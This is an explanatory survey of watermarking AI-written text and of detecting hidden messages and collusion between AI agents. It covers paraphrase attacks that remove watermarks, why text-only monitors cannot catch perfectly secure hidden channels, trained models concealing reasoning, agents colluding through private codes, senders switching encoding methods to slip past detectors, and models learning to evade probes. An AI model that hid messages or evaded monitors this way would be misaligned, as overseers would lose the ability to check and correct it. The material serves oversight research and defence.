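The numerator is the number of marked words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 words should contain about 100 marked words by chance, give or take 7. If it contains 140, z is 40/7.07, or 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 texts written without the key.

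In their test, 200-token outputs contained an average of 159.5 marked tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, including memorised passages, so the model had little choice of words.

Very short messages can't reach the threshold. The Northfield claim has 11 words, and even if all of them were marked, z would be only 3.3. A text needs at least 16 words to reach 4.

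### How length makes up for paraphrase

Someone who paraphrases a text without the key can't tell which words are marked, so about half of the replacement words will be marked by chance. Suppose a paraphrase reduces the number of marked words from 140 to 115 out of 200. Then z falls to 15/7.07, or 2.1, and the detector does not flag the text. But an 800-word text with the same share of marked words, 57.5%, contains 460 of them, so z is 60/14.1, or 4.2.

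Length helps because the excess of marked words grows in proportion to T, while chance variation grows only with its square root. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the length needed. If the share of marked words is γ(1 + ε), the text should reach a threshold of z at

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

For a share of 57.5%, ε is 0.15 and the answer is about 711 words. Halving ε would make it four times as long.

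Some evidence of the watermark usually survives because paraphrases reuse names, long words and phrases from the original. In the same study, volunteers rewrote texts to try to remove the watermark, but the detector usually still found it after about 800 tokens, even with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Automatic paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 also often shortened the text, sometimes by more than half, which left the detector fewer tokens to count.

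A watermarked passage can also be hard to find inside a longer human text. Suppose a 600-word document contains a 150-word watermarked passage with 120 marked words, and the rest is human-written. The z-score is about 3.7 for the whole document but 7.3 for the passage alone. The researchers therefore added a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score. Its threshold has to be higher because searching many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely.

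### Detection rates after paraphrase in 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested watermarks and detectors that work without them. They trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER, which rewrites whole paragraphs and can reorder their contents. The table shows how many 300-token texts from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, each detector caught before and after the heaviest paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of 1%.

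| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| word-level watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

DetectGPT relies on a language model's tendency to assign higher probability to its own wording than to slightly altered versions of it. Paraphrasing removes that difference. By an automatic measure, 94.3% of the paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original than the average human paraphrase is, so detection didn't drop simply because paraphrasing had ruined the text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

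### Searching the provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which a model's provider stores everything the model writes, so detection does not rely on a pattern in the text. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches for the most similar stored output, much as a fact-checker searches for a matching claim, and reports a match if the similarity is high enough.

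They tested the search on two databases of 15 million outputs each, with a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With only a million outputs in each database, it detected 98.3% and 90.0%.

The keyword method BM25 did better than embeddings, although the idea was to search by meaning. In a smaller test with 9,000 stored answers, BM25 found 95.2% of the heavily paraphrased GPT-2 XL answers and embeddings found 75.4%. That database held answers from three models to the same questions, so many entries were close in meaning, and the words that paraphrasing left unchanged probably helped to tell them apart. Short texts were much harder to trace. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only the first 20 tokens to search for, but the rate rose with length and levelled off at around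 50 tokens.

A search of the provider's stored outputs, unlike a watermark, can also help establish whether two messages are the same, because it finds a particular output that an investigator can compare with the suspicious text. But it can't recognise text from another company's model or from one that people run on their own computers.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The provider has to store what its model wrote for every user, and even a service that answers only "yes" or "no" could reveal whether a particular text is in the records. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of searches and offering them only to trusted users, such as college teachers.

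The storage and computing requirements look manageable. The researchers estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up 5 terabytes and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Accuracy at that size is less certain. They assumed two billion replies a month, more than 130 times as many as in either test database. Accuracy in the Wikipedia test fell by almost ten points when its database grew only 15-fold.

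Some false matches come from texts that people wrote first. If a user asks a model to recite the Gettysburg Address, the speech enters the database, and anyone who later quotes it appears to be quoting the model. Searching the model's training data as well would identify many such cases. Even so, Krishna and colleagues think a 1% false positive rate is probably too high in practice.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

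Another way to handle paraphrase is to watermark the meaning of each sentence. SemStamp, introduced in 2024, divides the space of possible sentence embeddings into regions. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions are marked, and the model generates candidates for the next sentence until one falls in a marked region. The detector counts the sentences that fall in marked regions. A paraphrase with nearly the same embedding will usually stay in the same region.

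SemStamp's weakness is that its check on each sentence depends on the sentence before it. If a paraphrase splits the fourth sentence in two, the detector may lose the evidence from that sentence and the fifth, because it now looks for the fifth in the wrong regions. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most paraphrases by GPT-3.5 changed the number of sentences. At a false positive rate of 5%, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91% to 22% after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, and to around 50% when one sentence in five was deleted.

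AliMark replaces this link with a long secret string of 0s and 1s. Each sentence has to carry the next few digits, which the detector reads from the sentence's embedding. To deal with splits and mergers, the detector tries other versions of the text, each of which joins one pair of neighbouring sentences or cuts one sentence in half. For a text of 20 sentences, that gives 40 versions including the original. The detector compares each version's digits with the secret string, allowing for missing or extra ones, and keeps the best match. An unmarked text of that length also has 40 chances of a good match, so the alarm threshold has to allow for that.

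Reordering sentences disrupts any method that expects a certain pattern at a certain position. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAMARK* that it can lower detection by up to 40%. SAMark uses the same marked region for every sentence in a reply, so each sentence's evidence depends only on its own meaning. But the model may keep producing similar sentences to stay in that region, so SAMark has to filter out repetitive candidates.

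*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) watermarks text using clusters of similar tokens instead of whole sentences. The key and the clusters of the preceding tokens guide the choice of the next cluster, and the model then picks a token within it. Replacing a word with a near-synonym from the same cluster therefore leaves the evidence intact. The method is also designed so that, averaged over the random choices, the model picks each token as often as it would without a watermark.

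### One method step by step

SemField is simple enough to follow in full. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, use the key to generate a list of random numbers, ω, which is as long as a sentence embedding and describes a direction in the embedding space. The generator then works one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence.
2. The generator computes each candidate's embedding and scales it to length 1.
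3. For each candidate, the generator adds this embedding to the sum of the embeddings already chosen. Call the result A.
4. It computes the score (ω · A) / |A|, where ω · A is the sum of the item-by-item products and |A| is the length of A.
5. It keeps the candidate with the highest score and moves on to the next sentence.

For example, let ω be (2, 1), and suppose the first sentence has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). One candidate for the second sentence has the embedding (1, 0), which makes the sum (1.6, 0.8) and the score 4/1.79, or 2.24. Another has the embedding (0, 1), which makes the sum (0.6, 1.8) and the score 3/1.90, or 1.58. The generator keeps the first candidate.

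The detector splits a text into sentences, adds up their embeddings and computes the same score. Since the order of addition doesn't affect the total, rearranging whole sentences doesn't change the score. Repeating a sentence doesn't inflate it either, because dividing by |A| cancels the repetition.

The score of a text written without the key should follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 should produce 1% false alarms. In practice, Gumma and colleagues needed about 2.56. The theory describes one text tested with many random keys, whereas a provider tests many texts with one key. Similar texts get similar scores, so an unlucky key could cause false alarms on many articles about the same subject.

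### How the methods compare after rewriting

Gumma and colleagues compared SemField with 12 other watermarks on continuations of news articles. The table shows the share of texts detected at a false positive rate of 1% for OPT-1.3B, one of the three small models they used. The last column gives the results after a much larger language model rewrote the whole text and tried to avoid the original words. SynthID is a word-level method from Google.

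| Method | No rewriting | Each sentence paraphrased | DIPPER | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's word-level watermark | 99.8% | 72.4% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| SynthID | 100.0% | 53.8% | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| SemStamp | 99.6% | 74.2% | 38.0% | 13.2% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| SAMark | 90.2% | 86.8% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| SemField | 97.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% | 69.4% |

Word-level methods detect unaltered AI-written text very well but are almost useless after a full rewrite. SAMark and SemField still detect about two thirds of the rewritten texts, but they miss more of the unaltered ones than word-level methods do. The low figures for word-level methods are consistent with the earlier result with human volunteers, because that result depended on having enough text.

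Adding unrelated material weakens SemField more than removing sentences does. When 80% of the sentences in a document came from other texts, SemField detected 37.4% to 52.8% of the documents, depending on the model. When 80% of the original sentences were removed, it detected 71.8% to 80.6%.

Diffusion language models need a different design because they fill in a row of blanks over many steps, in any order, so there is no finished next sentence to choose. *DENMARK* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the row into blocks. At each step, it tries several ways of filling some of the blanks in a block, temporarily fills the rest to estimate what the block will mean, and keeps the choice that best fits the key.

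DenMark detected 80.2% of rewritten texts at a 1% false positive rate, averaged across four models, three datasets and four kinds of rewriting. Its best rival detected 44.0%. The rivals were all word-level watermarks, so the result doesn't show whether DenMark is better than other meaning-level methods.

Among sentence-level changes, expanding each sentence made the watermark hardest to detect. On finance questions answered by the model LLaDA-8B, DenMark detected 81.6% of texts after ordinary rewriting and 67.9% after expansion. The rival method that performed best overall fell from 42.3% to 15.3%. Expansion adds words that the watermarking system didn't choose and moves the boundaries between blocks, so DenMark's detector tries several block lengths. To allow for the extra attempts, it multiplies the smallest probability of a chance result by the number of lengths tried. With five lengths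 and a smallest probability of 0.004, the corrected probability is 0.02.

Meaning-level watermarks take more computing time because the system generates a lot of text that it then discards. DenMark took 0.642 seconds per token, about 12 times as long as the same models without a watermark.

### Why a durable watermark can help a forger

Suppose a chatbot writes a long, accurate report saying that lead in the Northfield reservoir is "within the legal limit", and somebody changes this to "ten times the legal limit". Nearly all of the watermark survives, so the detector would attribute to the chatbot a claim it never made. Making a watermark more resistant to editing therefore makes it less useful for revealing tampering. Meaning-level watermarks have this problem too, since changing a name or number often has little effect on a text's embedding.

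In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered watermarked texts by replacing random words or reversing the sentiment, then checked whether a lower watermark score revealed the change. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of four existing watermarks revealed more than 23.1% of the altered texts in any test. SIR, which depends on the meaning of the preceding text, revealed none of the texts with random replacements.

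The Cocktail system puts two watermarks into every word choice. The durable one depends on the previous word, so an edit disturbs it only briefly, while the other depends on all the text so far, so an edit disturbs it from that point to the end. The detector reports intact text if it finds both watermarks, tampering if it finds only the durable one, and no watermark if the durable one is missing.

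Cocktail detected tampering in 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts, and it could still attribute 78.9% to 92.4% of the paraphrased texts to the model. Giving more weight to the durable watermark improved attribution but made tampering slightly harder to detect. A change in the last few words might also go unnoticed, because little text follows it.

Before computing either watermark, Cocktail normalises the text, for example by replacing lookalike letters from other alphabets. When such letters were swapped in, a change a reader would not notice, attribution was 100% with this step and 33.6% without it.

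A report of tampering doesn't show that the text's meaning has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake near the beginning could disturb the fragile watermark as much as changing the lead level. To tell which happened, an investigator has to get the original text, perhaps from the provider's stored outputs, and compare the claims in the two versions.

### Limits on any watermark

Ai and He calculate the best that any watermark could do against a paraphraser who can choose any wording with the same meaning. Suppose a model's possible replies have K different meanings, and meaning k has probability pₖ. If false alarms must stay at or below α for any human text, and the watermark must not change how often the model gives each reply, the lowest possible share of missed texts is

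the sum over all k of max(pₖ − α, 0)

If α is 1% and a question has two equally likely answers, "yes" and "no", even the best watermark misses 2 × 0.49, or 98%, of the replies. With 50 equally likely meanings, it misses 50 × 0.01, or half. With 100 or more, it need not miss any. A short factual answer therefore can't carry a watermark that survives every paraphrase, but a long essay might, because it could have said many different things. A watermark that can change what the model says can miss fewer replies, but it lowers the quality of the text somewhat.

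The formula assumes that the paraphraser keeps the meaning. A proof from 2023, *Watermarks in the Sand*, considers an attacker who needs only a text of equal quality. It makes two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make random changes that often enough preserve quality and that, with repetition, lead fairly quickly to a more or less random choice among all good responses.

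The final text then hardly depends on the one the model wrote. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag a large share of good responses, including those written without the key. Feng and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a theoretical result that detection is always possible with enough text. This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because more text helps only if rewriting leaves some trace of the watermark, and the attacker in the proof removes all of it.

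The proof's practical importance depends on its second assumption. That assumption is more plausible for a short product review, which has many acceptable versions, than for a long technical report, where random changes are likely to introduce mistakes. An attacker whose own model is good enough to guide this rewriting may also be able to use that model to write the text from the start. A watermark is therefore most useful against people who make little effort to remove it.

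### Detectors that need no watermark

If a text comes from a model without a watermark, a detector has to rely on the text's style. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used 73,193 texts, both New York Times articles and versions written by six language models. Eleven teams tried to distinguish human from AI writing and then to identify which model wrote the AI texts.

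The best system achieved an F1 score of 1.0000 at recognising AI text and 0.9531 at naming the model that wrote it. Other teams found the second task much harder than the first. The team that came sixth at recognising AI text, with 0.9880, scored only 0.4551 at naming the model.

The findings describe no test on paraphrased text, so the perfect score is weak evidence about it. The training and test texts also came from the same collection, so a classifier could succeed by learning how these six models write news. The competition took place in March 2025, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

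The organisers' baseline shows how sensitive such methods can be to their settings. It uses a language model to rewrite the text, then counts the changes, on the theory that models change AI writing less than human writing. It scored 0.8457 on the first task with one threshold and 0.5300 with another.

Krishna and colleagues also discuss an argument that if models improve until their writing is indistinguishable from human writing, even the best style-based detector can only guess. The argument doesn't apply to searching stored outputs, because the search looks for text the model has already written, however human it sounds.

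## Hidden messages between models

Text can carry a watermark because the same point can be worded in many ways. Two AI models could use that freedom to pass messages that their overseers can't find. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography.

Matching by meaning doesn't help here, because the visible meaning is harmless. Suppose two agents (AI models that act on someone's behalf) use the earlier code, in which any mention of Northfield means "go ahead". A Northfield bus timetable and a Northfield football result carry the same hidden message. If the agents' code depends on exact wording, two faithful paraphrases can carry different hidden messages.

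### The prisoners' problem

The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer G. J. Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. A warden reads everything they write to each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The prisoners share a secret key that the warden doesn't have.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P(m) be the probability that Alice sends the message m when she is hiding nothing, and Q(m) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding something. Cachin measures the difference by relative entropy:

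D = the sum over all messages m of P(m) × log₂(P(m) / Q(m))

If the two sets of probabilities are identical, D is 0 and the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin calls such a channel perfectly secure. Detection can become easier as D increases.

Suppose every message uses one of two equally good wordings. Alice normally uses each half the time, but when she is hiding something she uses one of them 60% of the time. D is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03.

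One such message tells the warden very little. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies a standard limit to AI agents:

recall ≤ false positive rate + d

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any group of messages. In the example, d = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a warden who accepts 1% false alarms can catch at most 11% of the messages that hide something.

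Small differences add up over a long correspondence, as they do in a long watermarked text. If a wording normally appears in about 500 of 1,000 independent messages, 600 appearances would stand out. Alice can avoid this by sending less hidden information or by matching the normal proportions exactly. If she matches them exactly, and the messages show no other pattern, reading more of them won't help the warden.

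### What a text-only monitor can't do

A monitor that sees only the text can't detect a perfectly secure hidden channel, however capable its underlying model is. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider such channels increasingly practical because a language model can express the same thing in many ways.

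Cachin's criterion depends on knowing what ordinary messages look like. A stream of random bits would count as perfectly secure if the prisoners' ordinary messages were also random bits, but Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange those. Ordinary messages are hard to characterize for AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a style that varies with the model and its training. Anwar and colleagues note that collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which texts hide nothing. Strange wording doesn't reliably indicate a hidden message, since training can also produce harmless oddities.

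The limit applies to a monitor that only reads messages. Whoever runs the agents can also observe what the receiver does with a message, rewrite the message before delivery, or examine the sender's internal activity.

### How well models can hide messages

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained GPT-3.5 to conceal one step of its reasoning in an ordinary-looking part of its answer. The model had to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and give an opinion to match. It matched the user's views 80% of the time with the hidden step and 54% of the time when it had to answer directly. In two of the six training runs, it failed to learn to use the hidden step accurately.

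Anwar and colleagues describe current models' ability to hide messages as "nascent". Models can reason in simple codes when told to, but they do worse as the text gets more complex. This assessment may already underestimate agents that can run programs. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites a study by Rippin and colleagues from the same year in which agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems. Ghanem cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues which found that hidden coordination can also develop during training if the rewards are badly chosen.

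Before two agents can work together secretly, they may have to find each other. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents recognised willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the full conversation missed many of these exchanges. A monitor that flagged every hint of shared purpose would also flag agents that were legitimately working together.

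### Comparing a receiver with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message lets its reader do. A hidden message should help the intended receiver more than it helps an outsider, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The auditor gives both models the same task, with and without the message, and compares their scores:

- gain = best score with the message − best score without it
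- gap = receiver's gain − outsider's gain
- normalised gap = 1 − (outsider's gain / receiver's gain)

Suppose the auditor asks two models, the partner and the outsider, whether a plan should go ahead, and each is right 50% of the time without the message. With a message about Northfield buses, the partner is right 95% of the time and the outsider 55%. The message therefore improves their accuracy by 45 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 1 − 5/45, or 0.89. Almost all the useful information in the message is available only to the partner.

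The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, so a long but irrelevant message produces no gap, while a single bit can produce a large one if it settles an important decision.

The researchers mostly tested the measure on written reasoning, which a model can treat as a message to itself. Current models hide things poorly, so the researchers created the hidden content artificially. In the simplest test, they showed the receiver its original reasoning and the outsider a copy with some of the words scrambled. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with every word scrambled.

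They also trained three models to track a series of coin flips. One learned to reason with four private code words, another with two of those four, and the third with none. When the four-word model was the receiver and the two-word model was the outsider, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the outsider's by 0.37. The normalised gap was therefore 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the outsider had learned none of the code words.

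The gap between the model with two code words and the model with none was 0.70. In another comparison, the outsider also lacked two of the receiver's code words, but the gap was 0.29. An auditor therefore can't predict the gap by counting unfamiliar words and has to measure how well an outsider copes with them.

A more realistic test used programs with a backdoor, a hidden function triggered by a secret input. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to encode its reasoning and measured how well other models could recover the secret from it. The gap between the trained model and the others grew as the researchers increased the training from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. GPT-4.1 without this training recovered the secret better than the newer GPT-5 did, possibly because models from the same family have similar habits, or because GPT-5 has stricter safeguards.

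The researchers also tested an encoding that everybody can read, which should produce no gap between the trained and untrained models. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. In the biased training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. Given the summaries, an untrained model predicted the decisions as accurately as the trained one, at about 88%, since any capable reader could pick up the bias from the tone.

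### Choosing the task and the outsider

The result depends on the task the auditor chooses. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested, which depend on words. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats, but an auditor who doesn't foresee a message's real purpose may still miss it.

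The result also depends on the choice of outsider. An outsider less capable than the receiver may gain less from an innocent message, which looks like steganography. But a small model sometimes gained more than the receiver from lightly scrambled reasoning, because it had been worse at the task to begin with, and the gap between the receiver's gain and the outsider's became negative. Comparing several outsiders helps, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is harder to explain by a difference in ability.

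A receiver with information about the test could deliberately do badly at it. It would have to estimate how well the outsider will do, because ignoring the message completely would look suspicious. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the outsider's identity secret. The test also misses a receiver that stores the hidden information and acts on it only after the audit.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

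*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a related test that doesn't need a separate task. The test rewords a message and checks whether the receiver acts differently. If the wording carries a code, rewording it should change how the sender's partner acts, but not how an outsider in the same position acts.

The experiment used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, two sellers shared a private code for telling one of them, the partner, whether to keep or lower its price. Afterwards, Denamganaï replayed the partner's recorded prompts with the original message and with a reworded one. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model, without the partner's private instructions and notes.

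Each listener's change in behaviour is half the sum of the differences in how often it takes each possible action after the original message and after the reworded one. If the partner keeps its price in 90% of replays of the original message and 30% of replays of the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest, the change is (0.6 + 0.6)/2, or 0.6. Denamganaï subtracts the change expected by chance between two sets of replies to the same message, then subtracts the outsider's result from the partner's.

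The table compares this score with the results of a language model that read either one colluding seller's messages or all the sellers' messages. There were ten markets of each kind.

| Market | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| no collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
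| shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| shared reward and private code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| private code and openly stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The replay test gave high scores only in markets with a code. The language model's answers did not help to find one. When it read all the messages, it flagged nine of the ten honest markets, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged fewer of the markets with a private code.

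This test can't detect the Northfield agreement. Any faithful rewording of the bus timetable would still mention Northfield, so the partner would behave the same way. Denamganaï shows that the score is zero in theory whenever both listeners respond only to meaning. The score was also near zero when the sellers colluded through a shared reward and had no need for a code.

The result comes from one market design and one model. A script wrote the coded messages. The experiment therefore shows that the test can catch a partner following a code, but not that an AI model would invent one. The sellers also did not try to evade the test.

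Replaying prompts also requires access to the agents, which an overseer may not have if they belong to different companies. Ghanem proposes a monitor for this situation that uses only messages, timing and calls to tools such as search engines. It looks for statistical links between what an agent does and the outcome of the market over many runs. To judge whether a link is real, it shuffles the agents' identities and recalculates the result:

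z = (observed link − average after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If the observed link is 8, the shuffled average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, then z is 3. The monitor combines z with other signals and sets its threshold using runs known to be free of collusion. This method could in principle detect codes carried by meaning, because it doesn't depend on rewording.

The method is still a proposal, because the figures in Ghanem's result tables are placeholders for measurements yet to be made. Ghanem does derive an upper limit on the monitor's advantage over guessing. If each message adds independently to the evidence, this limit falls by half when the monitor can see only a quarter of the colluding agents' messages. Agents that spread a message over several sessions would also be hard to catch if the monitor examined each session separately.

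### Rewriting every message

An overseer can try to destroy hidden messages instead of detecting them. US censors rephrased telegrams to do this during the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

A second model can rewrite each message an AI model sends before the receiver gets it. This is a form of normalisation, but here the receiver sees only the rewritten version. The overseer doesn't need to know the code, or even whether there is one.

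The rewriting model must be trustworthy. If it could read the hidden message and passed it on, rewriting would achieve nothing. Roger and Greenblatt therefore used the weaker GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers from GPT-4. They wrote programs to hide and recover messages, which they expected to do this at least as well as the models of the time.

To estimate how much information survived, they counted how often the receiver recovered a complete message of n bits. If this happens in a share f of the answers and the rest reveal nothing, the average number of bits that get through is

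n − f × log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) × log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For a 30-bit message that survives 5% of the time, this comes to about 1.2 bits per answer. That is slightly less than 5% of 30, because the receiver can't be sure which answers came through intact. The estimate may be low because it leaves out partly recovered messages, but two other calculations gave similar results.

After rewriting, nearly all the methods got fewer than 2 bits per answer through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, which makes it hard to conceal a long chain of reasoning. But a megabyte of messages could still carry about 3,000 bits, enough for 375 characters of plain text, and Ghanem notes that collusion may need only one to three bits per round. Denamganaï reports that in tests by Mathew and colleagues, one-bit messages designed to withstand paraphrasing got through more than 90% of the time on a set of mathematics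 questions.

Rewriting has the same weakness as the replay test, because a faithful paraphrase keeps any code carried by the meaning. A weak model may also be unable to replace some of the sender's choices. It might not know whether two steps in a program can safely be swapped, or might not think of another good example for an abstract idea. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising senders for text that is unusually hard to rewrite.

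How much rewriting worsens answers for ordinary users depends on the kind of text. It hardly affected the quality of mathematical explanations but lowered the score for answers to general requests by 8%. It harms poetry more than a plan or a medical explanation, because a poem's exact wording matters. At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added only 5% to the cost, but users had to wait about 50% longer.

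Anwar and colleagues tried a different kind of rewriting, which makes hidden content readable instead of removing it. They trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning so that an outsider could use it as well as the receiver could, without changing the receiver's answers. This nearly eliminated the gap between outsider and receiver. The method suits reasoning that the overseer wants to keep and understand, but the training needs a receiver that can already read the code.

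### When a detector decides what to rewrite

Rewriting only suspicious messages would leave most ordinary replies unchanged. Dimgba and Williams tested how much protection is lost this way. They hid short messages in replies from two small language models, using token choice, synonyms and invisible characters. All three methods worked for 104 replies, which gave them 312 replies with hidden messages and 104 clean ones.

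Their detector combined 17 measurements, mostly based on the probability that two other language models assigned to the wording. They tested it with a sensitive threshold and with a cautious one that was set to flag about 1% of clean replies. A separate program removed any invisible characters it found. The table shows how many hidden messages the receiver could no longer recover in full, and how many clean replies the system altered.

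| | Every reply treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| token choice: messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| synonyms: messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| invisible characters: messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| clean replies altered | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting model was equally good in every column. With synonyms, the cautious detector flagged one reply in 104, the same as for clean replies, so almost all the hidden messages passed through untouched. If the system delivers unflagged replies unchanged, then

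share stopped = share flagged × share of flagged messages that rewriting destroys

A better rewriting model can't make up for a detector that flags almost nothing.

An average over all three methods hides this failure. The cautious system stopped half of the 312 messages, with one false alarm in 104, but it would have stopped a sender who used only synonyms about 1% of the time.

Senders can exploit such a weakness by switching methods. In a smaller test with 48 replies, Dimgba and Williams let the sender switch between token choice and synonyms after a failure. After three changes, the receiver recovered 12 complete messages, compared with six when the sender kept repeating its first attempt. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Adding randomness to the rewriting had no clear benefit.

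Hidden messages made up a far larger share of this test than they would of real traffic, and the synonym messages were only one to four bits long. The sender could choose only from methods prepared in advance. Failing to recover a complete message also doesn't prove that nothing got through, since a different receiver might extract part of it.

No human judged whether the rewritten replies were still correct. In the smaller test, the average similarity between clean replies before and after treatment was 0.99, but the treatment left two thirds of those replies unchanged. Among the rewritten ones, the average was 0.96. A rewritten reply can be very similar to the original and still contain a wrong number or name, as the Northfield and Eastbrook sentences showed.

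The choice between rewriting everything and rewriting selectively therefore depends on the kind of text being sent. Losing the exact wording may be acceptable in short planning messages between agents, but a careless rewrite of program code or legal text could do more damage than the hidden message the overseer fears.

### Traits hidden in training data

Text can also influence a model without containing a message that anyone could read. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In one experiment, a teacher that preferred owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

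The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly harmful behaviour. The data in the main experiments again consisted only of number sequences, so a monitor that checked their meaning would have found nothing wrong.

This differs from the prisoners' problem because the teacher need not intend to send anything, and the student changes by training on the data, not by decoding a message. According to Nature Asia, the teacher and student were versions of the same model, such as GPT-4.1, and the mechanism is still unclear. The researchers tested mostly simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, so the results don't show how easily more complicated traits would spread.

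A record of which model produced the training data may be more useful to a developer than another check of the data's contents. If that model, the teacher, turns out to behave badly, the developer can find every student of the same type that was trained on its data. Cloud and colleagues also recommend monitoring what happens inside the models.

### Reading the sender's internal activity

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something from those numbers, such as whether the model is colluding. It checks the model sending a hidden message for signs of collusion, so it doesn't have to decode the message.

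Earlier results on the NARCBench benchmark made detecting collusion with probes look almost solved, according to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). But a colluding agent in such tests has usually been told to collude, so a probe might detect the instruction rather than the decision to follow it. The researchers therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. They also gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to collude.

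In a further test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the model, so no prompt mentioned it. The probes still identified these agents, even from messages written before any of them had said anything suspicious in public. This is better evidence that probes can detect something about the agents' aims, although a secret goal that arises in ordinary training might look different inside the model.

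*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for unusual internal states and checks whether they change what other agents do. In a simulated auction, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score stayed at 0.917 or above with up to 100 bidders, but only in tests where they all used the same model.

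Some of the collusion in that study used a fixed code, which is easier to detect than one that keeps changing. Models can also learn to evade probes, as Westphal and colleagues showed in a 2026 study that Dimgba and Williams cite. A probe that detects nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing, especially if training rewarded the model for evading the probe.

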